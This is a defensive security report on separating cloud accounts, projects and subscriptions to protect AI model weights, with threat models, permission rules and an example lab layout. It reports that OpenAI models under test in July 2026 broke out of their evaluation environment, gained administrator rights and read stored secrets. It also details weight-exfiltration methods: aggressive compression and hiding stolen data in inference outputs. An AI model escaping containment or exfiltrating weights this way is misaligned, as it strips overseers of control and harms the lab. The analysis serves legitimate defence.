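# Dividing cloud accounts and projects to protect AI model weights

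## Model weights in the cloud and the people who might take them

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training and that determine how it responds to input. Many AI companies train and run their models on machines rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, and each provider lets customers divide their rented systems into compartments with separate permissions. AWS calls such a compartment an account, Google Cloud calls it a project and Azure calls it a subscription; "account" here means any of the three. A company can put training in one account, evaluation in another and encryption keys in a third, so that an intruder in one does not automatically gain access to the others. But researchers, test programs and customer-facing servers all need access to the weights, and an intruder could use any of them to reach the weights.

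*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government might detect and respond to AI threats, explains why weights matter more than most other files. They are the product of the computing power, prepared data and algorithmic work used to make a model, and in some cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. The thief also escapes the developer's usage monitoring, content filters and account bans, which all run on the developer's servers, and can weaken the model's learned refusals through further training.

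A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Long training runs save checkpoints regularly so that a hardware failure erases hours of work rather than weeks. One model therefore has many saved copies, some nearly as good as the final version.

### Where the weights sit

Model weights are kept in three kinds of place. The first is object storage, a cloud service that keeps whole files in named containers (called buckets on AWS and Google Cloud) and sends them over the network to anyone with permission. Weights are usually stored there long term. The second is a cluster file system, a fast shared disk that hundreds of machines can read at once. The cloud's own permissions control which machines can attach to it, but after that ordinary file permissions often control who can open each file. The third is the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the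 arithmetic. A large model does not fit on one chip, so software splits it across many.

Few laboratories publish how they arrange this. The table gives a typical pattern, inferred from what each kind of work requires.

| Stage | Where the weights sit | People who touch them | Programs that touch them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Accelerator memory; checkpoints on the cluster file system, then in object storage | The engineers who run the training job | The training job, the scheduler, the checkpoint writer |
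| Research | Copies on research file systems and in object storage | Many researchers, often across teams | Notebooks, fine-tuning jobs, analysis tools |
| Evaluation | Object storage, then accelerator memory on test machines | Evaluation and safety staff | Test harnesses and the services that support them |
| Inference (answering users) | Object storage in each region, local disks, accelerator memory | A few operators | Inference servers, deployment tools |

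Research is probably the stage with the loosest control over weights, because it needs the most people and makes the most copies. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their evaluation environment and attacked outside systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives some direct evidence of how copies spread. During the clean-up, the company moved the checkpoints of one family of research models into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began rekeying them. By July 23 staff had reported the family's weights locked down, but on July 29 they shut down one more checkpoint that had turned up in the meantime.

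Encryption protects stored copies of the weights, but an accelerator ordinarily needs the unencrypted weights to compute. Confidential computing hardware keeps data protected even during computation. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. Using this hardware to protect weights and other components ranked fourth in importance.

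### How long a copy takes

The size of a model is its number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the bits used to store each one. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. Inference servers often hold a version rounded to 4 bits per parameter, which takes up 0.5 TB. A network link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so it can transfer the larger copy in about 27 minutes and the smaller in about 7 minutes. This assumes that the thief gets the whole link and that nothing slows the transfer.

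Few security teams could count on noticing, understanding and stopping an intrusion in that time. In the July incident, agents built on OpenAI's models first reached the public internet on July 8, and the alert that led the company to stop the evaluations came on July 19. Defenders who rely on interrupting the copy therefore have to slow it first with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave an environment in a given time.

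Compression makes such caps less effective. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) observe that ordinary compression methods must leave a model quick to run, whereas a thief can accept a slow and costly repair afterwards. Their method splits each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a short codebook, then repeats the process up to four times on the remaining error. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds the weights and trains the damaged model a little more.

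The researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to 1.15 bits per parameter. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. The repair used one billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, about 0.01% of the amount used in the original training. Random weights given the same repair scored 25.6, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed copy. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14.

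The larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse. It fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits and still lost five points at 3 bits, though its repair used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many. The paper also reports a 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, but that result is based on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, without full tests of what the model could still do. If the 1.15-bit result carried over to a trillion parameters, the copy would shrink to about 144 gigabytes and cross the 10-gigabit link in under two minutes, but nobody has shown this at that scale.

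The saving matters most where the exit is narrow. Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker who already controls an inference server but must hide the stolen data inside the model's ordinary answers to fake users. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the bits sent to each user per day, N the number of fake users and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. Their estimates for a model of 1.8 trillion parameters are 200,000 fake users at most and a hidden share of at most one tenth. If users receive only text, those upper figures give 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, the times drop to 118 days and less than four.

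The paper assumes a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which puts the chance of finishing the text-only theft unnoticed at about 0.25% without compression and 83% with it. These estimates are rough. A 32-fold compression leaves half a bit per parameter, and even the small Qwen model lost eight points at 0.58 bits. The paper also assumes that the daily chance of detection stays the same however active the attacker is. Even so, a cap that looks safe for the full-size file may be many times too high for a compressed one.

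### Identities, permissions and roles

An attacker can usually steal model weights from the cloud by acting as a user or service that already has access to them, and seldom needs to break the storage itself.

An identity is a person, program or machine that the cloud can recognise. A program's identity is often called a service account. A permission allows an identity to perform a specific action on a specific resource, such as reading the files in one bucket. This report uses "role" in the AWS sense, to mean an identity with no permanent password that others may take on for a limited time. (Google Cloud and Azure use "role" for a bundle of permissions.) A researcher might sign in under her own name, then take on a role called "evaluation reader" to fetch a checkpoint.

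When she assumes the role, the cloud issues a temporary credential, a string of characters that proves the right to use the role and commonly expires after about an hour. Expiry limits the damage if a credential leaks and someone finds it months later. It does much less against a thief who copies a fresh credential from her laptop, because transferring the full 2 TB takes only 27 minutes.

Administering a resource is different from reading its data. A bucket's administrator can create it, delete it and decide who has access, but may not have permission to open the files inside, while a researcher may be able to open every file but change no settings. The researcher's permission is more directly useful to a thief, but someone who can rewrite the access rules can often give themselves access to the files. Less obviously, anyone who can run programs under a role can read whatever the role can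 read, so permission to start jobs can amount to permission to take weights.

### The two attackers

Blast radius is the set of weight copies, keys and systems that an attacker can reach from one compromised identity. It includes what the identity can open directly and what it can reach in steps, for instance through a trust relationship, which is a permission that lets an identity in one account act in another. We use two attackers to measure blast radius below.

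The compromised researcher is anyone who acts with a researcher's identity, whether an outsider with a stolen session or a researcher who is bribed, coerced or dishonest. These cases are hard to tell apart in the cloud because the credentials are valid in all of them. Theft can also look like normal work, since researchers read many checkpoints in irregular patterns. A true insider has other options, such as carrying out a disk, which Brown and colleagues leave out of their threat model.

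A compromised service is a program that an attacker controls, such as an inference server, an evaluation job, or a smaller tool that supports them. The attacker gets all the permissions of the program's service account, and sometimes access to the machine's memory as well. Programs log in without a phone prompt, run all night, and in some cases routinely move terabytes of data.

The July incident shows how much an intruder can reach from one service. The agents started from an internal store of software packages, which many test workloads used with one shared credential. According to OpenAI, they went on to gain administrator rights over a cluster of machines and tokens for the company's cloud-hosted secrets store and its identity and access system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets. The agents were the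 company's own models trying to solve a test, but a human attacker who took over the package store could have followed the same path.

An attacker's likely patience, money and skill depend on who is behind the stolen identity. The respondents to Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as their top priority. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, a conflict of interest the paper discloses, though the company does not sell deterrence by governments. RAND, a research organisation, sorts protections for weights into five security levels according to the class of attacker each should stop.

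### The public record

In at least one publicly reported incident of 2026, an intruder reached model weights.

Fireworks AI runs open models for other companies. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials, and it first told customers that it had no evidence of access to their models. On November 9 it revised this to say that the attacker had also reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts, according to the summary of the company's bulletins in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). A second intrusion, on October 24, came through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines.

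Fireworks has thus confirmed unauthorised access to weights, but not the theft of a working model. The public accounts do not establish whose weights they were, how much was missing, or whether the attacker took a copy away. Since Fireworks mostly serves open models, the weights may well have been customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. The attacker also appears to have had a motive other than stealing weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the company tied the attack to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a victim's access to AI models and resell it. A victim can end LLMjacking by revoking the credentials, but has no comparable way to stop the use of copied weights.

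Two criminal cases concern insiders. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that a former Google engineer is appealing a conviction for stealing AI trade secrets, which include much more than weights. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, according to Tucker (2026), *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*.

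None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a complete frontier model. That may not be reassuring, because a theft with valid credentials can go unnoticed. Uber, a Fireworks customer, said that the intruder used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data from a cloud environment Uber had built, and that its alerts never fired. Fireworks first reported "no evidence" of weight theft, then about a month later reported that incomplete weights had been taken.

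## What an account, a project and a subscription each separate

A laboratory that keeps its weights in a separate account relies on the cloud provider to refuse requests from the laboratory's other accounts. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all do so by default, but they differ in who can allow these requests and in how many accounts a single permission can give access to.

### AWS accounts

AWS's guide to organising several accounts (2025) defines an account as an isolation boundary for identity and access management. An account contains identities and resources, and nothing in one account can use anything in another until someone explicitly allows it.

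To open access between two accounts, a lab normally needs a policy in each. A policy is a written list of permissions and prohibitions. An identity-based policy belongs to a user or role and lists what that identity may do, while a resource-based policy belongs to a resource, such as a bucket, and lists who may use it. Suppose a role in the evaluation account asks to read a checkpoint from a bucket in the training account. AWS decides as follows:

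1. In the evaluation account, AWS checks whether the role's own policy allows it to read that bucket, and whether any other policy there limits the role.
2. In the training account, AWS checks whether the bucket's policy allows that role to read, and whether any other policy there limits access to the bucket.
3. AWS permits the read only if both checks end in "allow". An explicit prohibition in either account overrides any number of permissions.

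AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* gives the example of Carlos, a developer whose role's policy allows full access to the files in another account's production bucket. The bucket's own policy lets his role read and write files but doesn't grant deletion, so he can save files there but not delete them. He also can't save files to a separate log bucket, because his role's policy explicitly forbids it.

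Checking access in both accounts lets each account's administrators control their own side. The check in the training account prevents other teams from granting themselves access to the weights. Without the check in the evaluation account, an outsider could open their own bucket to the lab's role, and a hijacked program using that role could copy checkpoints into it.

Within a single account, most resources need only one permission, in either the requester's policy or the resource's own policy (AWS, 2025), so moving checkpoints out of a shared account usually adds a second check. Encryption keys and roles are exceptions, because their own policies must always allow the request.

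That second check does little against an administrator, because someone with full rights in the evaluation account can rewrite the role's policy. Only the training account's controls would then limit access. Outsiders may also be able to reach the bucket without its policy granting them access. If the training account contains a role they can assume, AWS treats requests made under that role as coming from inside the account.

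AWS customers usually gather their accounts into an organization and group them into organizational units. A policy on a unit can forbid actions in every account beneath it, but it cannot give anyone access, so accounts do not inherit permissions from the organization or its units.

A customer runs the organization from the management account. AWS's *Design principles for your multi-account strategy* warns that an administrator there has privileged status over the whole organization. It also recommends that every account have an emergency role that only designated users in the management account can take on. AWS advises customers to keep ordinary workloads out of the management account, and weights should stay out for the same reason.

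AWS also divides its cloud into partitions, which are a stronger boundary than accounts. One partition covers China. According to AWS's *Cross account resource access in IAM*, neither roles nor resource-based policies can grant access from one partition to another.

### Google Cloud projects

Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* describes a project as a "trust boundary" within a company, with services in the same project trusting each other to some degree by default. A project contains resources and service accounts, but employees' identities belong to the company's domain rather than to any one project, so a researcher's stolen login may work in many projects.

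Google Cloud normally decides whether to allow a request by checking only the resource's allow policy, which lists the identities that have access and their roles (Google's term for bundles of permissions). Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies* explains that every identity is by default eligible to use any resource on Google Cloud. If the training project's administrators give a service account from the evaluation project access to the checkpoints, it can read them immediately, without approval from the evaluation project's administrators.

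Projects sit in a tree, with the organization at the top and folders in between. A permission granted at any level applies to everything below it. The permissions on a bucket therefore combine those granted on the bucket, its project, every folder above the project and the organization.

Google's documentation illustrates this with two employees. Kalani, a network administrator, has a role at the organization level, so Kalani can change the network in every project. Nur, who leads a development team, can manage the machines in one project. If a lab assigned roles this way, a thief with Kalani's credentials could change the network in the project that holds the weights, even if nobody in that project had given Kalani a role.

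A narrower grant lower down does not reduce what someone inherits. To take access away, an administrator has to remove the grant higher up or add a policy that blocks it. Google Cloud describes the full decision as three stages:

1. A principal access boundary, if one covers the identity, must include the resource. This policy limits where a set of identities can go, whatever roles they hold.
2. No deny policy on the resource, or on anything above it, may forbid the action.
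3. An allow policy on the resource, or on anything above it, must permit the action.

A principal access boundary gives Google Cloud something like the identity-side check on AWS, but the customer has to set it up. Each version of the boundary policy can block only a fixed list of permissions and does not restrict any others. An identity under two boundaries can reach any resource that either one includes.

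### Azure subscriptions

Microsoft's *Azure resource management fundamentals* defines a subscription as a container for billing and management. A subscription holds resources, but the identities that use them belong to a tenant, which is a directory in Microsoft Entra, the company's login service. Many subscriptions can trust the same tenant, but each trusts only one. Microsoft's *Introduction to delegated administration and isolated environments* places the identity security boundary at the tenant.

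A subscription depends heavily on its directory. Microsoft warns that moving a subscription to another directory removes users' Azure roles, makes key vaults (Azure's stores for keys and secrets) inaccessible until someone repairs them, and requires administrators to re-enable or recreate the identities that programs use.

An administrator grants access on Azure with a role assignment, which combines an identity, a role (a set of permissions) and a scope. The scope can be a single resource, a resource group (a set of resources within one subscription), a subscription or a management group. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?*, Azure first collects the assignments that apply to the resource. It refuses the request if one of them is a deny assignment, and otherwise looks for a role that includes the action. If that role comes with conditions, the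 request must meet them too.

Azure permissions add up, as they do on Google Cloud. A user who can change everything in a subscription can still change everything in one of its resource groups, even if they are also given a read-only role on that group.

Management groups pass role assignments and policies down to the subscriptions inside them. Microsoft's *What are Azure management groups?* says a directory has a single tree of management groups, up to six levels deep below the root. New subscriptions join the root group by default, and any role granted at the root applies to every resource in the directory.

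Nobody has access to the root group by default. However, Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* describes a setting that lets a Global Administrator, the most powerful kind of Entra administrator, assign roles in every subscription in the directory. If a lab keeps ten subscriptions in one directory, the same person can therefore gain access to all ten. Microsoft says that environments that must not share administrators need separate tenants, and Microsoft (2026) describes this arrangement for critical systems.

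### Networks, keys and hardware

The boundaries above control requests to the provider's services. They do not determine which machines can exchange network traffic, which key encrypts a file or which physical server runs a program, so two separate accounts may still share a network, a key and a server.

Companies often build one central network and connect many accounts to it. Microsoft's page on management groups gives the example of network resources in one subscription that serve applications in several others. If research and training machines share such a network, an intruder on a research machine may be able to connect to a training machine without having any cloud permission. The firewall and the training machine's own login then have to stop the intruder.

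Object storage ordinarily accepts requests over the internet, so cutting the network route between two accounts does not necessarily protect a bucket. A thief with valid credentials can often still download checkpoints from a laptop at home.

Two accounts can also encrypt their files with the same key. An intruder who can use that key and fetch the encrypted files can read the weights in both accounts. The lab can avoid this when it copies checkpoints between accounts, since AWS can re-encrypt a file with the destination account's own key during replication. Separate keys can also divide files within a single account, because a reader without permission to use a file's key cannot decrypt that file.

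Finally, opening a second account does not move anything to a second machine. Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls documentation* calls the company's services "multi-tenant", which means many customers use the same underlying systems. The provider's software keeps customers apart, and a serious flaw in it could expose one account to another however carefully the lab had written its policies. Renting whole servers keeps other customers off those servers, but the storage service behind them is usually still shared.

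### An attacker who controls the research account

Suppose a lab stores its finished checkpoints in a weights account, and an attacker gains full administrator rights in its separate research account. No permission outside the research account refers to that account or any identity in it, and it is not the AWS management account. No provider documents this exact case, but the rules above largely determine whether the attacker can reach the weights.

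On all three clouds the attacker can:

- read, copy or delete the files stored in the research account, including researchers' copies of the weights, unless a separately controlled key protects them
- run programs under the service identities that the account's machines use
- change the account's permissions, for example to let an outsider download its files
- search its disks for passwords and credentials that work elsewhere
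- alter files that other accounts read, such as datasets or software packages.

The attacker cannot read the files in the weights account, start machines there or change its permissions. The separation has worked, although the research copies may be nearly as valuable as the finished checkpoints. The attacker could still reach the weights account through stray credentials or altered files. If a researcher left a working credential for that account in a notebook, the attacker could use it too. If the weights account installs software from the research account, the attacker can try to plant a program in that software. The July intrusion at OpenAI began in a shared package store of this kind.

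Azure differs slightly in that members of an Entra directory can look up its other users by default. An attacker with a researcher's login could therefore use the directory to choose the next target.

Suppose the research account runs a program that catalogues every checkpoint in the company. To save effort, an administrator makes a single grant, at the level of the tree above both accounts, that lets the program's service identity read stored files.

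| Cloud | How the administrator makes the grant | What the attacker can now read |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | No inherited grant exists. The nearest equivalent is a role in each account that the program can take on. | Files in every account that contains the role, unless a key policy refuses |
| Google Cloud | A file-reading role on the folder that contains both projects | Files in every bucket of every project in the folder, including projects added later |
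| Azure | A file-reading role on the management group that contains both subscriptions | Files in every storage account beneath the group that accepts Azure roles, including in subscriptions added later |

The attacker still has no administrator rights in the weights account and cannot read the memory of its running machines, but these limits hardly protect the finished checkpoints, which are stored files. On Google Cloud and Azure, one grant has extended what the attacker can reach from a single account to a whole branch of the account hierarchy. Equivalent access on AWS takes more work to set up and leaves a visible role in each account, though a lab that creates its accounts from a template could add the role to all of them without much thought.

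The people who run the weights project may not notice the change. On Google Cloud, seeing permissions inherited from a folder requires permission to view the folder's policy, which a project team may not have. They could check every grant on their own project and still miss the catalogue program. Microsoft's *Understand scope for Azure RBAC* recommends granting access at a narrow scope because the scope determines which resources are at risk if someone compromises the identity.

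A principal access boundary could block the catalogue program on Google Cloud by confining the research project's service accounts to that project. The lab should apply the boundary to a folder of research projects. If the lab applies it only to the project, the setting that binds it is stored in the project the attacker controls, and the attacker may be able to delete that setting. With no other boundary in place, the service accounts would again be eligible to use any resource.

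### Limits across the whole organization

Organization-wide policies let a lab set limits above the level of a single account. On AWS, service control policies limit what the identities in chosen accounts can do, and resource control policies limit how anyone can use the resources there. Where both apply, AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* requires both of them and the identity's own policy to allow an action. Google's organization policies restrict settings, such as whether a company can share resources with identities outside it, although Google Cloud notes that a policy set lower in the tree replaces the one above unless it is set to inherit. Azure Policy can limit the regions in which machines run, and a subscription's owner cannot change a policy set above the subscription. Google's VPC Service Controls put a data perimeter around chosen projects, which blocks copying from a bucket inside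 to a bucket outside even when the user has permission for both. Google Cloud cautions that the perimeter does not block access to third-party services on the internet, so an attacker on a machine inside could still upload weights to one unless the lab also restricts the machine's network access.

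## Standard cloud layouts and where the weights go in them

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft each publish a recommended arrangement of accounts, called a landing zone. AWS defines it as a starting cloud environment with default accounts, networks and security settings. A company builds it once, then adds its own programs and data. The providers wrote these layouts for businesses of every kind, and none of the general layouts has a designated place for model weights.

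### The AWS layout

AWS describes its layout in a general guide to organising accounts and in the Security Reference Architecture, a more detailed design that assigns security services to particular accounts. Customers can build the layout by hand or have Control Tower, an AWS service, set up part of it.

The management account is at the top, and the other accounts belong to organizational units (OUs). The main OUs below come from AWS's *Configuring account structure and OUs* and its best practices for managing OUs.

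| OU | What it holds | Policies AWS suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The log archive and security tooling accounts | Nobody may change or delete the central logs |
| Infrastructure | Shared networks, login services and backups | No application workloads |
| Workloads | Production and test versions of the company's applications | Tighter control over production |
| Deployments | Pipelines that build and release software | Separate rules from the applications they release |
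| Sandbox | Developers' experiments | No connection to internal networks |
| Exceptions | Accounts with unusual needs, such as a confidential new application | Custom policies for each account |
| Suspended | Closed accounts, or accounts that an intruder may have breached | A ban on every action |

An account for weights would fit most naturally under Exceptions or in its own OU. AWS's general argument for keeping data in a separate account is that it limits how many people can read or manage the data.

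Control Tower creates the Security OU and, optionally, the Sandbox OU. The customer creates the others. Control Tower required a fixed structure until version 4.0 (AWS, 2025). A lab with an unusual layout can now choose from more than 750 ready-made controls without rearranging its accounts.

AWS's *Best practices for the management account* also recommends a policy at the top of the tree that stops accounts from closing themselves or leaving the organization. Without it, an intruder with full rights in the weights account might be able to remove that account from the organization, and the organization's policies would then no longer apply to it. AWS adds this policy automatically to organizations that customers created through its web console after July 10, 2026. Customers with older organizations have to add it themselves.

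### The Google Cloud layout

Google Cloud calls its layout the enterprise foundations blueprint and supplies code that builds it. The blueprint has six main folders:

- **Bootstrap** holds the pipeline that builds everything else.
- **Common** holds the projects that all environments share, including one for logs and one for security alerts.
- **Networking** holds the shared networks.
- **Production, nonproduction and development** each hold workload projects, a project for encryption keys and a project for passwords and other secrets.

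Google Cloud's *Preventative controls for acceptable resource configurations* lists 18 restrictions that the blueprint applies to the whole organization. These include bans on public storage buckets, machines with public internet addresses, long-lived key files for service accounts, and grants of access to people outside the company's domain. The restrictions apply even to highly privileged project users, although someone who manages organization policy can make exceptions for a folder or project.

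Employees normally get view-only access to the foundation. To change it, they submit code for review, and after approval a pipeline makes the change using a privileged service account. An intruder with a stolen employee login can therefore do much less harm than if employees had administrator rights. The pipeline has those rights instead, so an intruder who takes over its service account, or gets malicious code through review, could change most of the foundation.

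Two features that would help protect weights are off by default. The blueprint sets up a data perimeter that can block copying to outside buckets, but only as a dry run, which blocks nothing. Google Cloud's *Deploy the blueprint* warns that enforcing the perimeter can break existing services until the customer defines exceptions. The blueprint also leaves off data access logs, which a lab needs to find out who read a checkpoint, because they can be large and expensive.

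### The Azure layout

Azure landing zones divide subscriptions into platform subscriptions, which hold services for the whole company, and application subscriptions, which hold individual workloads. A central team usually runs the platform subscriptions, which typically cover identity, connectivity (the shared network) and management (logs and monitoring). Each application team has broad rights in its own subscription and connects to the central services.

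Management groups contain the subscriptions. One group holds the platform and another holds the applications. The applications group commonly has two groups beneath it, "corp" for applications that connect to the internal network and "online" for those that face the internet. Other groups hold sandboxes and decommissioned subscriptions.

Companies attach rules to these groups through Azure Policy, which Microsoft describes as Azure's primary governance tool. For example, a rule on the corp group might forbid public internet addresses. Microsoft advises starting with a small set of essential automated policies, testing them and adding more later.

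### Why logs and security tools have separate accounts

All three layouts copy logs to a central place because an intruder who gains full control of a workload account can often delete the logs stored there.

On AWS that place is the log archive account. AWS's *Foundational OUs* strongly recommends keeping only logs there, because very few people then need access. *Service integration accounts* limits access to compliance staff, investigators and their tools. Most people should search the logs from elsewhere. *Security OU* tells users of AWS's central log service to query the data from the security tooling account or another analysis system. AWS gives even security administrators only read access to the archive. *Benefits of centralized logs* recommends an alarm whenever anyone uses write or administrator permissions on the log storage.

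Security staff do their daily work in the security tooling account, using scanners, alarms and dashboards that sometimes include software from outside vendors. All this activity gives an intruder more ways into this account than into the log archive. In the Security Reference Architecture, staff use the tooling account to manage CloudTrail, the AWS service that records requests, but the records go to the log archive. An intruder in the tooling account might stop new recording but should not be able to erase the old records.

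Google Cloud's blueprint similarly has one project for logs and another for security alerts. Azure's management subscription traditionally combines logs and monitoring, so a lab that wants to separate them needs another subscription.

A central log archive is useful only if it contains the right events, and CloudTrail does not record reads of stored files by default. A lab could therefore have a full history of settings changes but no record of who downloaded a checkpoint. AWS advises turning on logging of file reads for critical buckets. GuardDuty, its threat detection service, can monitor file reads without these logs, and new installations do so by default. However, GuardDuty looks for suspicious behaviour, and use of a researcher's stolen login may look normal.

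### The risk in a tooling account that can read everything

Security staff need to see what other accounts contain, but they rarely need to open the files there. AWS offers a ready-made permission set for each level of access. With ViewOnlyAccess, a security engineer can see resources and their metadata, such as a file's name and size, which is enough to check that a 2 TB checkpoint exists and has the right settings. ReadOnlyAccess also lets the engineer read the contents of files, which usually means they can download the checkpoint.

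Control Tower goes further than either. According to AWS, it gives the tooling account two roles in every account Control Tower manages. One role can read the files in storage buckets across the entire organization, and the other has full administrator permissions. The tooling account is named the audit account in Control Tower versions before 4.0 and the Config aggregator account from 4.0 on.

Nobody can assume these roles just by signing in. Two other roles in the tooling account can assume them, and only Lambda, an AWS service that runs short programs, can use those two. This prevents casual misuse, but an intruder with administrator rights in the tooling account could probably write a Lambda program, run it under one of the two roles and copy checkpoints from every managed account.

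A lab could write the encryption key's policy so that the file-reading role cannot decrypt the weights. The administrator role is harder to exclude because, if Control Tower also manages the keys account, the same role exists there and may be able to rewrite the policy. It would be safer to leave the weights and keys accounts outside this arrangement and give the tooling account a custom role that can read only settings and metadata. The security team would then have to monitor those two accounts without some of Control Tower's automatic repairs, which seems acceptable because the accounts should rarely change.

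In the Security Reference Architecture, the tooling account may also have control over each account's root user, the original login with full access. A user there with the right permission can restore a root login that the company had deleted. A lab should grant that permission only in an emergency.

The same problem can arise on Google Cloud through the harmless-sounding basic Viewer role. Google Cloud warns customers against this role because it includes access to read all data, yet its *Recommended user groups and Identity and Access Management roles* suggests it for a group that reviews resources across the organization and for another that views audit logs. A lab that copied the list could give people access to checkpoints when they only needed to see what resources exist. The blueprint avoids this for auditors by limiting their group to the logging project.

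### Why the management account should run no workloads

Service control policies have no effect on users and roles in the management account. If a lab relied on such a policy to stop programs from sending data outside the company, a training job in the management account would be exempt from it.

A hijacked program in the management account could also reach other accounts. Control Tower creates each new account with a setup role that the management account can use to configure it. If the program's permissions include assuming that role, an intruder could use them to enter the weights account directly.

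AWS recommends moving as many tasks as possible from the management account to other accounts. For instance, its document *The management account, trusted access, and delegated administrators* assigns most security services to the tooling account. This reduces the number of people who enter the management account but makes the tooling account more powerful.

A young company may start with a single account, train models there and later create an organization from it. That account becomes the management account, and the company cannot choose a different one later, so it has to move the training jobs and weights out.

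Google Cloud and Azure have no exact equivalent. On Google Cloud, the bootstrap folder deserves similar care because its pipeline can change the other folders.

### Layouts for AI workloads

AWS's *Integrating a traditional cloud workload with Amazon Bedrock* describes a layout for companies that use AI models in their products. The company's application runs in one account and sends requests to a separate Generative AI account, which gives access to Bedrock, a service for using models from AWS and other developers. The separation restricts access to sensitive data in the AI account and lets the company apply different controls to each account.

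This is of limited help to a lab that trains its own models, because a Bedrock customer usually does not hold the weights. AWS's newer AI security guide (AWS, 2026) focuses on the services that provide models and tools rather than the infrastructure beneath them.

Google Cloud's blueprint for generative AI and machine learning is closer to what a lab needs because it covers training. It adds projects for three environments:

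1. Data scientists write code and experiment in an interactive environment.
2. An automated pipeline trains and tests the model in a non-production environment.
3. The company deploys the approved model in a production environment.

Data scientists can bring data into the interactive environment and change it there, but they cannot move it out or give others access to storage they create. Their notebooks (web pages for writing and running code) do not allow file downloads. They choose machines and storage buckets from a catalogue of approved templates. A data engineer must approve any new code they want to run in the pipeline.

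A lab could apply the same one-way rule to weights, so that checkpoints enter the research environment but do not leave it. The catalogue may be harder to adopt, because researchers inventing new training methods often need configurations that no template covers. A lab that granted frequent exceptions would lose much of the catalogue's benefit.

On Azure, an AI workload can go into an application subscription like any other.

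### How a frontier lab differs from an ordinary customer

The standard layouts usually protect production more tightly than development. AWS's *Dedicated accounts structure* allows development and test accounts to have different security policies from production accounts. This makes sense for a bank, which can test its software on made-up customer data. But an AI lab's researchers need real weights for many experiments, so its research account may contain files as valuable as those in its production account.

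Researchers also run code that nobody else has checked. Google's blueprints rely on people reviewing code before it reaches the foundation or the production pipeline, but a lab with 200 researchers could hardly have a colleague approve every experiment. So its research account has to contain the damage from any malicious program running inside it.

AWS sets quotas for each account, and its layout generally puts separate applications in separate accounts. This is harder to do with accelerators, because a lab may have one enormous cluster that is too expensive to leave partly idle. If training, research and evaluation jobs take turns on the cluster, they run in the same account, and the lab has to rely on the scheduler, file permissions and the isolation of each machine to keep them apart. Splitting the cluster between accounts would restore the account boundary, but some accelerators would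 sit unused whenever one group had too little work to fill its share.

AWS suggests inspecting network traffic at a central point in the network account, but large weight files can also make this slow. If a lab sent a 2 TB checkpoint to 100 groups of machines, an inspection point that handled 100 gigabits per second would need about four and a half hours to process the 200 TB. Engineers would be tempted to send checkpoints around it, and if they did, the routes that carry the weights would have the least inspection.

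The Security Reference Architecture also assumes that all accounts operate in a single AWS Region, a group of data centres in one geographic area. AWS tells customers to repeat the design in every Region they use. A lab that serves users from several Regions therefore has to set up its controls in each one, along with a copy of the weights.

Many of a lab's users may be AI agents. The groups in Google's foundations blueprint are for human jobs, such as auditor or network administrator. AWS recommends giving each agent its own identity instead of a copy of a person's, with temporary credentials that cover only its task. An agent that uses a researcher's identity can reach everything the researcher can, and investigators may struggle to tell which of the two opened a file. Separate identities solve both problems only if the lab also gives the agents narrower permissions, which takes effort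 when one researcher can start hundreds of them.

### The example lab

The layout below is an illustration for an invented laboratory with 200 researchers and three model families, called A, B and C. No real lab or provider has published it.

The lab has nine working accounts, plus a management account that two administrators can enter and that runs no workloads. In the last column, "call" means to use something in another account.

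| Account | Owner | Who may enter | What it holds | Accounts it may call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Weights team of 6 | Two team members together, for repairs | Finished checkpoints, with one bucket per family; no machines | Keys; research, evaluation and inference, to deliver copies |
| Keys | Key team of 4 | Two team members together, for repairs | Separate encryption keys for each family in each account that stores it | None |
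| Training | Training infrastructure team | 30 training engineers | The main accelerator cluster; checkpoints from current runs | Weights, to add checkpoints; keys; software builds, to fetch packages |
| Research | Research platform team | 200 researchers and their AI agents | Notebooks, a smaller cluster, working copies of all three families | Keys; software builds, to fetch packages and submit code for review |
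| Evaluation | Evaluation team | 25 evaluation staff | Test machines; copies of models under test | Keys; software builds, to fetch packages |
| Inference | Serving team | 12 operators | Inference servers; released models | Keys; software builds, to fetch packages |
| Software builds | Build team | 8 build engineers | Source code, build machines, the package store | None |
| Log archive | Records team of 3 | Two team members together, for investigations | Logs from every account | None |
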